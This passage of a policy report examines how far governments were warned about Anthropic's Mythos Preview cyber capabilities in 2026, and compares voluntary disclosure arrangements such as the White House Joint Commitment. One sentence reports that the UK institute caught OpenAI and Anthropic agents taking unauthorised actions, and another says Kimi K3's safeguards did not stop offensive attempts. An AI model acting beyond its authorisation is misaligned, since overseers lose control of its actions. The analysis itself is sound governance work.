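Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real and large jump in writing working exploits. The jump came about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have produced a model this capable around November. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because reports of new vulnerabilities rose at the same time as spending on the search for them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits the project's partners with finding more than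 10,000 serious flaws by June, but that total could likewise reflect a better model, more searching or both.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

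A foreign cyber agency can use a developer's lead over its competitors to prepare, but in this case the lead was short. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic's announcement, and planned to publish the model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step simulated attack, though only once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Learning what Mythos could do a month earlier would have given an agency almost a third more time to prepare.

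### Which governments knew, and when

Anthropic told its home government first. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company said it had briefed senior US officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities before the launch. The briefings included CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed American safety institute). Relations were poor at the time because the government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic also offered to help officials evaluate the model, but in April it was not clear whether they had accepted.

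The British government got more than a briefing, because its institute had access to the model early enough to publish results on 13 April. The launch statement doesn't mention this or any other contact with a foreign government. It refers only to "ongoing discussions with US government officials" and an offer to work with "local, state, and federal representatives".

Most of continental Europe had little information beyond the public announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in the week after the launch. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and those talks had given it some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left out of Anthropic's spooky AI party* quotes a spokesman for the Dutch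 agency as saying the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details".

| Government or agency | Known position in mid-April 2026 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic had briefed it before the launch | Opposed wider access in May; restricted two newer models in June |
| United Kingdom | Had tested the model and published results | Reportedly did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September |
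| Germany | In talks, without access | No reported change |
| European Commission | In contact with Anthropic, but would not say whether about Mythos | Four or five meetings by 11 May, without access |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Declined to comment | Received an invitation, then lost it in June |

Some companies knew about Mythos before nearly all these governments did, and by 7 April many of Anthropic's partners had already been using it for several weeks. Governments that Anthropic had not informed may have had their first warning by accident, when a badly configured website exposed a draft blog post about two weeks before the launch. In the draft, Anthropic warned of models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond.

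Most of the complaints came from Brussels. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access to the model. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not depend on private companies or foreign decisions "to understand and protect its own critical vulnerabilities". Another member, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, demanded access "on equal terms". Anthropic had also missed a parliamentary meeting on the subject after being invited at short notice.

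The Commission had limited legal means to insist on access. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* said the company could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in May that the Commission would make sure it received access, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began in August.

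These European officials wanted access to the model so they could test their own banks and networks. They also wanted a reliable account of what it could do, so they could decide how urgently to prepare. Anthropic could have sent that account without giving anyone access. Its public statement gave every government a general warning at once, but the agencies lacked the detail and had no time to prepare before everyone else knew.

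### The home government as gatekeeper

Anthropic at times supported sharing. In April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was excited for the governments "of all our allies" to use the technology, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. But Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also invited ENISA.

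Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign access to the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order shut out cyber defenders from partner countries as well as foreign staff at American companies.

Early users of Mythos Preview kept their access, but ENISA lost its invitation, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The order did not appear to specify which existing members could continue, so Anthropic in effect decided case by case. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

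This complicates one defence of the Seoul text, which is that a home government can pass on what it learns. Washington may have shared warnings about Mythos in private, but its visible actions were to slow the model's spread to allies and then to stop the spread of its successors. But the order concerned access, and published descriptions of it don't mention any ban on telling foreign officials what the models could do.

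### What remains unknown about the Mythos warnings

Neither Anthropic's public statements nor the press coverage seems to settle several points that matter for judging the case:

- the date of the briefing in Washington, and whether US officials told any ally
- when the British institute received the model, and whether it alerted the other institutes in its network before publishing
- whether Anthropic contacted Seoul, Tokyo, Ottawa, New Delhi or Beijing before 7 April
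- whether ENISA got its invitation back after 30 June, or the Commission used its August powers to obtain access

The last two matter most for this subject. If Anthropic briefed ten governments in confidence, the system worked better than it appears to have. If it briefed only two, then even a developer that publicly worried about "economies, public safety, and national security" left nearly every affected state to find out from the news.

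Whether Mythos crossed a threshold also depends on what "threshold" means. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, yet the company wrote in June that the programme had taught it how to respond "when models cross important capability thresholds". Anthropic evidently thought Mythos had crossed some threshold, but a foreign official could not have found it in the policy.

### Agreements between companies and foreign institutes

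A government that doesn't want to wait for an invitation can sign an agreement with a developer. In June 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI safety institute. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports, citing the science ministry, that the two sides will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information to develop a safety assessment that reflects Korean language and society. OpenAI already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, so three of its four partners are outside the United States.

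The ministry's description covers testing methods but does not mention notice when a model crosses a risk threshold. If the invented developer from the earlier sections had signed the same terms, Korean officials could help design a test and learn how the developer runs its own. But the terms would not require the developer to tell them that model C had completed 74 of the 100 virology tasks. The two sides still planned a working-level meeting to settle the details, where they could add that requirement.

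OpenAI went further with the EU in May. It agreed to share GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, with the AI Office, businesses and governments, and to have its engineers give security briefings. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer gave European officials a dangerous model to examine, which Anthropic had not done, but OpenAI still decided whether to share a model and which one.

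Such arrangements are fragile. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The government did not criticise the company directly. A few weeks earlier, the institute's testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions. There is no evidence that this affected Anthropic's decision, but an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has to consider how the company might react to criticism.

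### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six have also signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so only after the summit. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

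1. Internal controls monitor the model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
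4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This commitment is firmer than the Seoul text in two respects. The companies accepted monitoring during training without the qualifier "as appropriate", and they agreed to bring in outsiders, whereas the Seoul text only requires them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. But the commitment sets no threshold for intolerable risk and no point at which a company must stop.

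It also leaves governments out of the reporting chain. If model C reached its score of 74 under these rules, the monitoring should detect it, the internal team and the auditor would check that the monitoring had worked, and any problem would be reported no further than the board committee. The Seoul text at least recommended telling the home government, but this document doesn't mention telling the US government, even though the American president signed it.

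Supporters can fairly call the framework a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as "in many ways a positive step", with some questions about governing frontier AI still unanswered. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026).

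The weak point is the quality of the assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the commitment does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection still holds, because a foreign government could rely on an audit only if it knew what the auditor had examined.

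Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In early December the administration's AI task force added deadlines, under which companies should have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and their controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses the deadlines.

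### Pledges from New Delhi, Dumfries and London

The summit series that began at Bletchley Park continued in New Delhi in February 2026. The companies' voluntary pledges there mainly concerned testing in more languages and data on how people use AI. Both are useful to countries without a frontier developer but don't address dangerous capabilities.

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, which organises policy discussions, published ten principles from the meeting. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability. LaCasse quotes a promise to build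 models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are.

The foundation says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to describe human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Its announcement mentions no risk thresholds and no duty to inform a government. That omission is reasonable in a statement of values, but it means a company could endorse "prudence" and later not disclose that a model had crossed a risk threshold, without obviously contradicting the statement.

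The most promising proposal came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who warned on 30 November that AI was approaching a "tipping point" and called for global cooperation. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

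Disclosing risks, and not only incidents, could include sharing a test result from a model that has harmed nobody. The G20's membership is also promising, because the United States, China, South Korea, Canada and France are home to eighteen of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments. The other two companies are from the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member. Neither the Bletchley testing statement nor the Seoul governments' texts had the support of both the United States and China.

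Getting both to agree will be hard. In October, the same week that news of the Joint Commitment spread, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). "Disclosure" could also still mean publishing a yearly report, telling a company's home government or alerting every state where people use the model. Only the last would create the duty to inform foreign governments that the Seoul commitments lack.

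| Text | Risk thresholds | Who should receive information | Disclosure to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company sets its own | The public, with exceptions; "trusted actors", including the home government, as appropriate | Allowed, not required |
| OpenAI's agreement with South Korea's institute, June 2026 | None mentioned | The institute, on testing methods | Technical exchange; no notice of a crossing mentioned |
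| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | None | A committee of the company's board | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None mentioned in the announcement | None mentioned in the announcement | None mentioned in the announcement |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Still to be negotiated | Still to be negotiated | Possible, under "disclosure of risks and incidents" |

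### Speed, secrecy and judgement

Mythos illustrates the advantages of voluntary and bilateral arrangements. The British institute published its findings six days after the announcement, while the Commission had a detailed law but still could not enforce it. Companies can also use their judgement to report risks that a rule does not cover. A duty to report crossings of a company's own thresholds would not have applied to Mythos's hacking ability, but Anthropic briefed US officials anyway.

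Secrecy also mattered because Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system, and most of the details were dangerous until the flaws were fixed. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Sending the full list to dozens of governments, some of which run hacking operations, could have helped attackers exploit the flaws.

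A company also has reason to prefer recipients who can use what they get. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers while minimizing leaks and bureaucracy. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the British institute had "a proven track record". The institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million of public money, while the AI Office had struggled to hire, partly because its rigid pay scales could not compete with private companies.

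These points justify limiting who gets a model or a list of unfixed flaws. They are much weaker reasons for withholding a short notice that a model can carry out certain kinds of attack and will reach its first users on a certain date. A government would not need a laboratory to interpret such a notice, and Anthropic published most of that information on its website on 7 April.

### Dependence on a company and a capital

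The case against relying on such arrangements is that a government's knowledge depends on decisions it can't influence. In May, two American companies whose models had comparable hacking abilities treated the same European officials in opposite ways. Within weeks, ENISA was invited in as a partner and then excluded again, though it had done nothing to deserve either change. Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks.

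A state's access to models depends heavily on its standing, which is hard for a newcomer to gain. Companies let an institute test important models only once it is credible, and it becomes credible by testing them. Britain started in 2023, when its prime minister could ask three chief executives for access in person. A country that sets up an institute now has less to offer, and most countries have no institute at all. Even Britain's standing did not guarantee it early access to Mythos 5.1.

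Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access to the best models. They describe this access as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, "without regard to alliances". When the June order took effect, users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

A guarantee of notice should be easier to obtain than a guarantee of access, because giving notice is a small burden on the company and does not provide anyone with a model that could be used as a weapon. OpenAI's framework already has High thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its agreement with South Korea, the company could promise to tell a named official within a fixed number of days when a model reaches either threshold. South Korea would then know before the public did, though its neighbours would need their own agreements.
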